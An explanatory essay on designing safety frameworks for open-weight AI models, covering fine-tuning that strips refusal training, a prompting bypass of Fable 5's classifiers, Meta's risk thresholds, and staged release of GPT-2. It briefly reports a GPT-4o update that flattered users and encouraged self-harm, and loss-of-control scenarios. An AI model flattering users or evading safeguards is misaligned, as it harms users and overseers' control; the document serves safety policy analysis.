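# Designing safety frameworks for AI models whose weights cannot be withdrawn

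## What changes when released weights cannot be recalled

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most commercial AI products instead use hosted deployment, in which the developer keeps the parameters on servers it controls and offers access through an app or a programming interface. Many large developers publish a safety framework that specifies which dangerous capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts.

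Much of what these frameworks require assumes that the developer hosts the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapted an earlier framework stage by stage and found that many of its rules depend on the developer still being able to restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models. A developer that publishes its weights loses these powers over every copy that others download, so its framework has to make up for the loss before release.

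### Weights and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them gradually to improve the outputs, so the finished weights hold what the model has learned. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, treats them as central to the debate about openness. A developer publishes weights by posting them as files on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can then run the model without needing anything more from the developer.

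People often call such models "open source", though the developer usually keeps the training code and data private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "open-weight" for that reason, and it describes a range of release options. Outsiders could not use Google's Flamingo at all, OpenAI let customers adapt GPT-5 through its own interface without handing over the weights, and anyone could download Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1.

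Downloadable models are close behind hosted ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, counts the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight systems. He cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months. If that estimate is right, a hacking ability that worries the developer of a hosted model will probably be available for download within a year.

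Companies adapt general AI models to their own language or line of work by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers normally train a model to decline dangerous requests, but someone who holds the weights can train it on examples in which it complies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews attempts to prevent this. Attackers have consistently undone the leading safety-training methods within dozens of training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). The best defences have lasted around several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes of computing and cost only tens of dollars.

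Only one person has to remove a model's safety training, because the modified model is as easy to share as the original. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of variants with the safety training deliberately removed are already on Hugging Face. Tse and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safety training unintentionally. They add that the largest open models take substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, so at the frontier the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

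### The parts of a safety framework

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks in late 2023. By December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks differ considerably in detail, but they usually follow this sequence.

1. **Threat scenario.** The developer describes who might cause what harm with the model's help, for instance a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known biological weapon.
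2. **Threshold.** It names the level of capability at which the scenario becomes a serious concern. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is meaningful help to such a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. What the model adds to what the person could do without it is its uplift.
3. **Evaluation.** It tests whether the model has reached the threshold. This takes elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do through prompting, tools or further training.
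4. **Safeguards.** If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds protections such as refusal training, filters and account checks.
5. **Decision.** It judges the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after it has counted the safeguards, and goes ahead or stops.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, describes this as an "if-then" structure with two kinds of threshold. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer examines it more closely and adds protection. A later threshold, on residual risk, determines whether the developer may proceed. It can be a development threshold, the risk level at which training may not continue without further safeguards, or a release threshold, the level at which the developer may not make the model available in a given form. OpenAI's framework has both. A model at "High"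 needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one at "Critical" needs them during development, whatever the company plans to do with it.

All twelve frameworks that METR compared include deployment safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit the developer to full elicitation. The frameworks therefore rely heavily on the fourth step. A hosted model that crosses a capability threshold can still go on sale if safeguards reduce the residual risk enough, and some of those safeguards work only because the developer runs the servers.

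### What a host can do after launch

Anthropic used most of the available controls on Claude Fable 5 in about three weeks. It launched the model on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each exchange and block what looks dangerous. It also kept customer data for 30 days so that staff could study attacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model past these protections and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company responded by cutting off every customer.

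According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms, and it restored access on 1 July. Anthropic considered the finding minor, and in its tests several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Although the episode is therefore poor evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous, it is good evidence of how quickly a host can act, even on an order it thinks is a mistake.

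*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which opposes open release only for frontier systems, lists the controls a host has over a model and observes that the host loses each one for any downloaded copy. The table groups these controls by what remains after a download.

| Control | Hosted model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Filter requests and answers | Covers every exchange | Whoever runs a copy can switch the filter off |
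| Monitor use | The developer can spot and investigate abuse | The developer sees only the traffic on its own service |
| Limit or ban users | The developer can slow or close an account | The licence still sets terms, but a banned user can run a copy |
| Patch | Reaches all users at once | Reaches only those who choose to install it |
| Withdraw | Ends access | Ends the official download; existing copies keep working |

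Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, learned from outside evaluation that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

Developers and hosting sites can still reduce access to a model after its weights are released. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a model becomes much less accessible when its developer stops serving it. Hosting sites can delete uploads that break their rules, although they struggle to find them all, and researchers are developing ways to trace which model a given copy descends from. These measures can hinder casual users somewhat, but they have no effect on copies held on private machines.

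### Two attempts at withdrawal

Microsoft has tried to take published models back at least twice. In April 2024 some of its researchers released WizardLM 2, a language model, and removed it within hours because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Company policy called for a Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before release, according to a report relayed in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported.

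The second case lasted days instead of hours. In late August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a system that turns text into long recordings with up to four synthetic voices, and then learned that people were using it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". According to the volunteer behind a backup package, also named *VibeVoice* (2025), the company deleted the larger version's weights from Hugging Face and took down the code on 4 September. The volunteer had already saved both. The backup preserves Microsoft's first explanation, which was that it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could not meet that condition because it no longer controlled the copies. The notice on Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page now mentions only the code's removal, and the page still links to a smaller version's weights. *vibevoice-models*,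 a Hugging Face collection that also includes a model from December 2025, offers the deleted weights with a note that their original licence still applies.

Microsoft's reasons for withdrawing the models were a missed toxicity test and unintended uses, which are very different from the weapons and cyberattacks that safety frameworks address. But the two cases are strong evidence that a few hours is long enough for released weights to be copied.

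### What follows for the design of a framework

A developer that hosts a model can publish its weights later, but it cannot withdraw weights it has already published. If a hosted model contributes to some harm at a steady rate, the total damage is that rate multiplied by the time the developer takes to notice and act. If the weights are public, the harm continues for as long as the copies stay useful, and the developer cannot shorten that time. The same mistake does more damage when weights are public, so the capability limit should be lower. Tse and colleagues reach that conclusion about evaluation triggers, which they want developers to set more conservatively for open weights. In practice, this means leaving a larger safety margin between measured capability and the threshold to allow for error and later gains.

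Waiting keeps the option of publishing open, and the developer can learn from widening access in steps meanwhile. But the value of waiting depends on what other developers do. If a rival has already published a similar model, holding back prevents less harm. This is the argument for judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. Özcan and colleagues raise a different concern, that the irreversible choice to release weights rests on the developer's judgement alone, with no shared standard.

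Tests also have to cover models that do not exist yet. A developer evaluates the version it is about to publish, but the people it worries about will run a fine-tuned version, a merger with another model, or the same weights with better tools. Techniques that researchers invent later will also work on weights already released. Testing only the release version would reward superficial safeguards. A developer can also use worst-case fine-tuning, training the model before release to be as dangerous as an attacker could make it and measuring the result. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. They also warn that trying every attack is infeasible, since even plain fine-tuning varies in its data, length and settings. Testing will miss some dangers, which is another argument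 for the margin.

The hardest consequence is that anyone holding the weights can strip out removable safeguards, such as filters and refusal training. If a framework assumes they offer no protection against a determined attacker, the residual risk of an open release is close to the risk of the model without them. A company may then be able to host a model responsibly behind strong filters but not to publish its weights responsibly. Researchers are working on durable safeguards, which are meant to survive further training, for instance by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. But Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to increase the resources an attack requires. Until someone shows that durable safeguards can increase them enough, withholding the weights may be the only dependable safeguard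 for the most dangerous capabilities. Even that works only if nobody steals the weights, and eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include security measures to prevent theft.

A framework has to weigh the benefits lost by withholding weights. Tse and colleagues stress outside research, some of which is impossible without the weights, along with local use of private data, adaptation to neglected languages and a wider spread of power over AI. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, argues that open weights support competition and give customers control over their own systems, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed at once, and OpenAI and Google followed within days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and critics including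 David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, suspect that safety rules for open models would mostly protect the companies that sell closed ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement published by Anthropic that he opposes a ban and regards open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He accepts much of the letter but doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years. He wants mandatory testing of both open and closed models before release to settle such questions.

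## Separate limits for training and for release: Meta's frameworks of 2025 and 2026

A developer with a dangerous model has to decide whether to keep training it and whether to release it. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) set a level of risk at which it would stop development and a lower one at which it would not release a model. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced that document in April 2026, keeps both levels but lets Meta proceed at either one once it has shown that its safeguards work.

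### What each level triggers

Both documents start from catastrophic outcomes, such as people with little skill obtaining a known biological weapon. Meta breaks each outcome into threat scenarios, or ways it could happen. In one, a small group without much training learns enough science to complete complex laboratory work. Meta then rates a model by how much it would help someone carry out any of the scenarios.

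| Rating | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Critical:** when it applies | The model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment |
| **Critical:** what follows | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
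| **Critical:** access to weights | A small number of experts | Heightened controls, overseen by named executives |
| **High:** when it applies | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| **High:** what follows | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| **High:** access to weights | A core research team | Heightened controls and protection against theft |
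| **Moderate:** when it applies | No significant uplift | No substantial contribution to any scenario |
| **Moderate:** what follows | "Release" | "Deploy" |

The change was smaller than the labels suggest. In 2025 a "high" rating barred release, but Meta was to add safeguards until the risk fell to moderate, and it could then release the model. "Stop development" first meant a pause, during which Meta would reduce the risk as far as it could and look for other obstacles between the scenario and an actual catastrophe. If it found some, it would write new scenarios around them and rate the model again. If it found none, development would stay paused until Meta had adequate safeguards.

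The default did change, though. Under the 2025 rules, a model could not advance until someone made the case for it. Under the 2026 labels, the default is that the model will advance, subject to conditions. These conditions set a stricter standard of evidence, because Meta must now validate its safeguards as well as implement them.

Under the 2026 framework, a model can be critical because Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment, yet Meta may deploy a critical model if mitigations bring the risk down to moderate. These conditions contradict each other if applied to the same deployment at the same time. Meta would have to develop a new safeguard or restrict access further, so the rule still bars the deployment it first planned. The condition for continuing to train is also loose in the threshold table, which requires catastrophic risks to be "within acceptable levels" without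 defining those levels. The accompanying text is much easier to hold Meta to because it requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

The 2026 rules should also apply sooner. Meta defines a model that "substantially contributes" to an outcome as a material factor in it, and one that "uniquely enables" the outcome as an essential controlling factor. Far more models could meet the first definition than the second. The cyber scenarios changed in the same direction. In 2025 the main one was a fully automated break-in at a company with state-of-the-art defences. In 2026 it is a substantial contribution to a break-in at a company with ordinary defences, although the damage now has to be large. It is less clear that Meta lowered the threshold at the "high" level, because the old standard there was "significant uplift", which may not differ much from a substantial contribution.

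Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announces the new version of the framework and calls it "more rigorous". That is fair as to coverage, since Meta added loss of control (people no longer being able to direct or shut down an AI system) to the existing domains of cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and promised a report on each frontier release. But it became harder for outsiders to check whether Meta acts on a risk rating as the framework requires. If Meta had rated a model critical in 2025 and kept training it without new safeguards, it would clearly have broken its own rule. Under the 2026 version, people would have to argue about whether the safeguards were good enough. The two executives who assign the rating, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, also decide on deployment.

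Meta has since renamed the framework again. On 15 October 2026 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of its main model family. Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it evaluated the model under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and found that the model met the thresholds required for release. Meta therefore still uses some form of release threshold, but the announcement does not give the thresholds or explain how they differ from those of April.

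### Why training can go further than release

A developer that has trained a dangerous model can still restrict it to a few staff, use it to develop safeguards, or delete it. Publishing the weights ends those options, which is the basic reason to allow more risk in training than in release.

A rough calculation shows how much more. Suppose that publishing a model would cause an expected harm *H*, and that if the developer keeps the weights there is a probability *q* that someone steals them. Suppose also that the developer's own use of the model causes an expected harm *I*. If a thief could do as much damage as the public could, then

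expected harm of keeping the model = *qH* + *I*.

If internal use does no harm and theft would do as much harm as publication, keeping a model that has a 5% chance of being stolen carries a twentieth of the risk of publishing it. With a 50% chance, it carries half. The assumption about theft is crude. A thief might not share the weights, which would limit the damage, but a group that can rob a large AI company is probably better than most downloaders at using what it takes.

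The gap between the two limits also lets companies build models that are acceptable only behind filters, which they could not do if training had to stop at the level where publication becomes unsafe. A company needs such a model to measure what its filters achieve, and Meta typically rates a version with no safety measures applied. The drawback is that a single decision could release any model above the release limit, and a company that has paid for the training will want to sell the result.

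The harm from internal use can be large enough to reverse the order of the limits. Meta considers misuse for cyberattacks or weapons more likely once outsiders have access, but thinks loss of control may be about as likely in any form of deployment, including use by its own staff. In one of its scenarios, AI speeds up AI development until new abilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. A model that can do this is probably most dangerous when used by whoever has the most computing power, which may well be its developer. Withholding the weights from the public would do little to reduce that danger, so the development threshold would have to be stricter than the release threshold.

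### Weight security as a condition of training

If a model's weights are stolen, the developer is in nearly the same position as if it had published them, except that it may not know about the theft. Security therefore has to be in place before training produces a model worth stealing, so it belongs in the development threshold.

Meta's definitions partly reflect this. For chemical and biological weapons, whether Meta counts a model as critical depends partly on whether it could contribute to a scenario before full deployment. Meta says this could happen through theft of the weights, internal use or the model's own autonomous action. Meta also explains that strong security can force a pause in training, because the company cannot fully restrict a critical model's weights to very few people while giving access to the larger team that active development needs.

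In both versions of its framework, Meta promises to secure a critical model only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but it attaches no such qualification to its promise for a model rated high. The promise is therefore weaker for the model that would do the most damage if stolen. A framework should state explicitly that the developer will stop training if adequate security is not feasible.

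The other weakness is that Meta starts the heightened controls only once it has rated a model. It typically repeats its evaluations when training is nearly or completely finished, and by then it may have stored dangerous intermediate versions for weeks under ordinary protection. Meta reduces this risk by comparing each planned model with similar existing ones and watching for warning signs during training, but it does not commit to securing a model according to the rating it expects.

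This matters more for a developer that intends to publish. At the moderate level, Meta lets security depend on the deployment strategy, which is reasonable, since there is little point in guarding a file that anyone will soon be able to download. But the developer does not know that a model is moderate until it has tested it. A company that guards its weights lightly because it plans to publish them could discover after its final tests that it should not, and by then it may already have lost control of them. Until the decision to publish is final, it is safer to protect every frontier model as though it will stay private. Meta does at least have to account for its security practices, and its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the first under the 2026 rules, has a section on weight security and explains the decision to deploy.

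### Safe to host, unsafe to publish

A model that could substantially help a novice with a biological weapon might pose moderate residual risk behind a host's controls but high residual risk without them. If one limit covered both kinds of release, the developer would have to either withhold an acceptable hosted product or allow an unacceptable download.

The 2025 framework had little to offer here. Meta did consider the form of release when it planned its tests, but the forms it listed were internal deployment, limited release and full release, and full release could mean either a product or a set of weights. That may be because Meta was then mainly a publisher of weights and stated that it intended to go on releasing models openly. The 2026 version has five forms:

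- internal deployment, for Meta's own staff
- limited deployment, to vetted outside parties
- controlled deployment, to a small percentage of a product's users
- closed release, across Meta's products without the weights
- open release, with the weights

Meta can now decide on each form of release separately. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September without saying whether it would publish the weights.

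Meta uses the same three ratings for every form, but it varies the attacker it imagines and how hard it tries to bring out the model's abilities. The cyber rules are the most specific. They mention scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps) and APIs (the programming interfaces customers use to reach a hosted model).

| Form of deployment | Attacker assumed when testing safeguards | Version of the model tested for cyber capability |
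|---|---|---|
| Internal use and continued development | None given among Meta's examples | The base model |
| Meta's apps and ordinary API access | Someone using the best known prompting attacks | The base model with scaffolding and tools |
| Open weights, or an API that allows fine-tuning | The same person, who can also train the model further | All of the above, plus fine-tuning |

If Meta is considering publishing a model, it also commits to training the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. This is a form of worst-case fine-tuning. Meta applies the same principle to hosted models. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* explains that API customers could build their own scaffolding around the model, so Meta took that into account in its evaluation.

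Because the tests differ, one model can have two cyber ratings. Meta begins with simple hacking challenges, each with a single target and few defences, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. This threshold is fairly sensitive, since a model that succeeds on only 13% of single attempts will reach 75% over ten if attempts are independent and the challenges equally hard. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated "high" for that form of deployment, and Meta will not deploy it that way before running harder tests. To confirm the rating, Meta looks for results such as the model fully compromising a simulated corporate network without setting off any alarms.

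Suppose a model solves 60% of the simple challenges with ordinary tools and 80% after fine-tuning. It would count as moderate for an ordinary API and provisionally high for publication. Meta could host it straight away but would have to investigate further before publishing it.

If the further tests confirm the "high" rating, Meta needs safeguards that bring the risk back to moderate against an attacker who can retrain the model. Safeguards that the attacker can remove cannot do this reliably. Applied strictly, the 2026 rules therefore have roughly the same effect on a dangerous open-weight model as the earlier "do not release" rule, and they mainly relax the limits for hosted models. But strict application would require Meta to disregard refusal training and filters, and its example criteria for biological risk rely on how often the model refuses.

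The table also shows a gap in the tests for internal use. Meta tests cyber capability there on the base model alone, although its engineers have the weights, the best tools and the means to fine-tune, as a thief would. If theft is the reason for a development threshold, the tests behind that threshold should be as demanding as those for publication. Meta does better on biological risk, where it tries to estimate the maximum capability of both the base model and the planned deployment.

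Meta promises to update its published report "promptly" after certain changes, including a model's move from closed to open release. That does not necessarily mean before the weights are released. A late update matters less for a hosted model, because outside experts who find an error in the report can still persuade the company to restrict access. Once the weights are published, their criticism would come too late. Meta released Muse Spark Open with results in a model card and a short technical summary, with the full evaluation report still to follow.

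### Two limits or three

A good argument for Meta's approach is that the amount of risk a company tolerates should not depend on the form of access, because an attack that kills thousands of people is equally bad whether the attacker used an app or a downloaded model. The form of access affects how likely the attack is, and testing should assess that likelihood. A company that tests the fine-tuned model and also applies a lower risk limit to it may be counting the same danger twice. Varying the tests also works for new kinds of access that have no threshold yet.

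A weakness of Meta's tests is that they use the tools and scaffolding available in the current ecosystem, so they cover only what an attacker could do now. This is adequate for a company that hosts its model, because it can test again when better tools appear. But suppose a fine-tuned model scores 72% on the simple challenges, just under the alarm threshold, and Meta publishes it. If a better agent framework raises the score to 80% a year later, Meta will have followed its rules but will be unable to withdraw the weights.

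Grouping open weights with fine-tuning APIs has the same flaw. Attackers can do similar things to the model in both cases, so it makes sense to assume similar attacks. But a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the training data, close an account or end the service, and it can do none of these once it has released the weights. A test of the attacker's abilities will not detect this difference in what happens after a mistake.

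A separate threshold for open release would address this. The developer would set it before seeing the results, with a margin below the level it accepts for a hosted model. In the example above, a limit of 60% for publication would have kept the 72% model on Meta's servers while the company learned more. Fine-tuning covers what attackers can do today and the margin covers what they may be able to do later, so the same danger is not counted twice. An outsider could also check a fixed number more easily than a judgement about which attacks are realistic.

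The size of the margin is hard to choose because there is little evidence on how much a model's abilities will grow after publication, so any figure is partly a guess. A margin that is too wide will block models that would have done more good than harm. A limit on raw capability could also penalise a developer that has found a durable safeguard, unless the developer measures capability after an attacker has tried to break that safeguard.

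A third limit, for publishing weights, seems worth having for models close to the "high" level. Training would depend on security and internal risk, hosting on the risk left with all working safeguards in place, and publication on the risk left after an attacker has removed every safeguard that can be removed, plus a margin. Meta could adopt this and keep its three ratings. It would only have to specify how far below the "high" threshold a moderate model must be before an open release, and which safeguards count toward that assessment. The third limit would make no difference for models far below the threshold.

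### How other developers divide the decisions

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* resembles Meta's original design. It sets a "High" limit on deployment and commits OpenAI to halting further development of a "Critical" model until the company has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. It has no separate level for releasing weights. Like Meta in 2026, OpenAI adjusts its testing to the access it plans to give, and the tests include fine-tuning the model if it intends to release the weights.

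The chipmaker NVIDIA also publishes models. In its 2025 risk policy, it committed to letting only essential staff access a model's weights at first if the model showed frontier capabilities before deployment. It also planned to limit how freely customers using its customisation service could fine-tune such models without safeguards. These measures protect a model while NVIDIA holds it and while customers use it on NVIDIA's service, but they stop being effective once the weights are public.

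The 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sorts models into three zones. Green models can be deployed routinely, yellow ones need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red ones call for suspending "development and/or deployment". The "and/or" leaves unclear whether a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to keep training, which Meta addresses with its two levels. The yellow zone is more helpful for deciding whether to publish weights. Nobody can control the deployment of a published model, so a strict reading would allow publication only in the green zone.

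The 2025 framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, matches dangerous capabilities to a required level of deployment safeguards and a required level of security. G42 restricts deployment if it cannot reach the required safeguards, and pauses work on the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required security. The framework rightly makes weight security a condition for further development, and it suggests a check on any decision to publish. A developer that believes it must protect a model's weights from theft has no good reason to publish them, unless it has since made them safer in a way that a thief could not undo. Under Meta's 2026 rules, a "high" rating triggers protection against theft, so every model that Meta rates high and then wants to publish would have to pass this check.

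## Widening access in steps before publishing weights: GPT-2 and Thinking Machines

A developer that is unsure whether a model is safe to publish can use staged release, first offering a smaller version or access only through its own servers, and watching what happens. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it, by publishing larger and larger versions over nine months. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models, proposes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* to widen access to a single model in steps, publishing the weights last. In both cases the developer gives up some early benefit to gain time and information, so the delay is worthwhile only if someone uses that time and information well.

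### GPT-2's nine months

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that the company would publish only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", for example in misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

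OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and it hoped to limit how many did so at first while the field discussed what to do. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey of large AI models, describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. In May 2019 OpenAI turned the one-off decision into a plan to release the family of models gradually, assess the effects after each release, and meanwhile share the larger versions with selected partners.

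| Release in 2019 | Parameters | How credible readers found its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a Cornell University survey that OpenAI described in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. OpenAI published weights at every stage, so it could not undo any of the releases. It protected itself by releasing weaker versions first, because a mistake with one of them would have done less harm.

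### What OpenAI learned

Much of the evidence came from the partners. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had hand-picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure measures a human and a model working together. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology.

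OpenAI also found that it could not rely on software to spot the model's writing. Its best detector caught about 95% of text from the largest version, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. Because most text online is written by people, even a small error rate can make most of a detector's flags wrong. Suppose that one post in a hundred is machine-written, and that a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of human posts. Only about 16% of the posts it flags will be machine-written.

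By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found "no strong evidence of misuse". This is hard to interpret because the model may have been fairly harmless, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have happened where OpenAI could not see it. The company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

OpenAI's restraint seems to have influenced several other developers for about six months, which was the clearest result of its staged release. More than five groups told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but when it wrote its August update, nobody had publicly released a full-size version. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged releases. AI21 Labs, a startup, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model and pointed out that this matched what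 others had released. Larger models were public by November, but OpenAI said it completed its staged release plan anyway to give the field a full test case.

The plan never specified what result would stop the release. In the August post releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that the findings on persuasion made it generally more cautious. It also warned that a partner's findings or malicious use could change its plans for the largest version. A partner then showed that extremists could adapt the model, and OpenAI still released the largest version. That may well have been the right decision, but outsiders could not tell what evidence would have changed it.

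OpenAI also gave the small rise in credibility from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to publish the largest model. But comparing each version only with the last makes any increase look small if the steps are small enough. The rise from the May version to the November one was more than four times as large. A developer that stages its releases should also compare each new model with the first one it released.

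Some critics thought OpenAI had overstated the danger. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review. The fast.ai blog post *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the model but did not insist that OpenAI was wrong. It also argued that judging malicious uses takes an interdisciplinary team with a knowledge of history. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise as practice, saying that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that someone had to create them if none existed.

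### The stages Thinking Machines proposes

Each stage of GPT-2's release used a different model, while Thinking Machines would give people increasing control over a single model. What the company learns at an early stage would therefore apply to the model it might publish. The company could also reverse any stage before the last, provided that nobody leaks the weights.

| Stage | What people can do | What it is for |
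|---|---|---|
| Limited hosted access | Selected defenders send requests to the model | They find weaknesses and patch their systems early |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders train the model on the company's servers | They build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Research access | Vetted safety researchers examine the model's internals | They study how safeguards fail and how dangerous the model could become |
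| Monitored public access | Anyone can use the hosted model | The company looks for misuse that could grow once controls come off |
| Open weights | Anyone can download, run and modify the model | Everyone gets the full benefits, and the company loses control |

Early access is modelled on Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which let a small group of trusted organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that they could prepare before the public had it. Security researchers do something similar when they privately tell a software maker about a flaw and give it time to write a fix.

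The most distinctive step is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers supply their own data and training methods but the weights stay on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines argues that this captures most of the benefits of openness. It accepts that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than ordinary hosted access, but the provider keeps a host's usual controls. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this step. The argument is still sound, at least for customers willing to send their data to someone else.

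A model can skip stages and may never reach the last one. At each point Thinking Machines would choose "the most open option the evidence supports", considering both the model and how well prepared the world is for it. A model too dangerous to publish now could become safe enough later if defences improve. The plan seems meant mainly for future models, since the company had already published its Inkling models after concluding that they would probably add little to the risk from existing open models.

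The company admits that it has not worked out the rules for moving between stages. It lists four open questions:

- what evidence should justify moving to the next stage
- how uncertainty should affect that decision
- what changes in capability or accessibility should pause the process
- how to measure whether defenders are ready

Thinking Machines plans to publish a more detailed framework that includes stop conditions. Until it does, its proposal lacks them, as OpenAI's plan for GPT-2 did, and a company that wants to publish can always conclude that the evidence supports the next step. A useful rule would be set before the first stage begins and would name a test, a result that blocks publication, and a person outside the product team who can enforce it.

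The choice of who gets early access also affects what the developer learns. Outside testers may soften their criticism if they depend on the developer for access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers instead, which would also make them more likely to try a wide range of uses. This seems particularly worthwhile for the research stage, when reports of problems are most valuable.

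Staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted launch, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A leak can turn any early stage into publication without warning, which is another reason to secure weights that the developer plans to publish.

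### Different tiers for different models

*Beyond the Binary* proposes setting each model's level of access according to its risk. Most models could still be open to everyone, but some might stay restricted for good. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, its developer could let only credentialed researchers download it, as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights.

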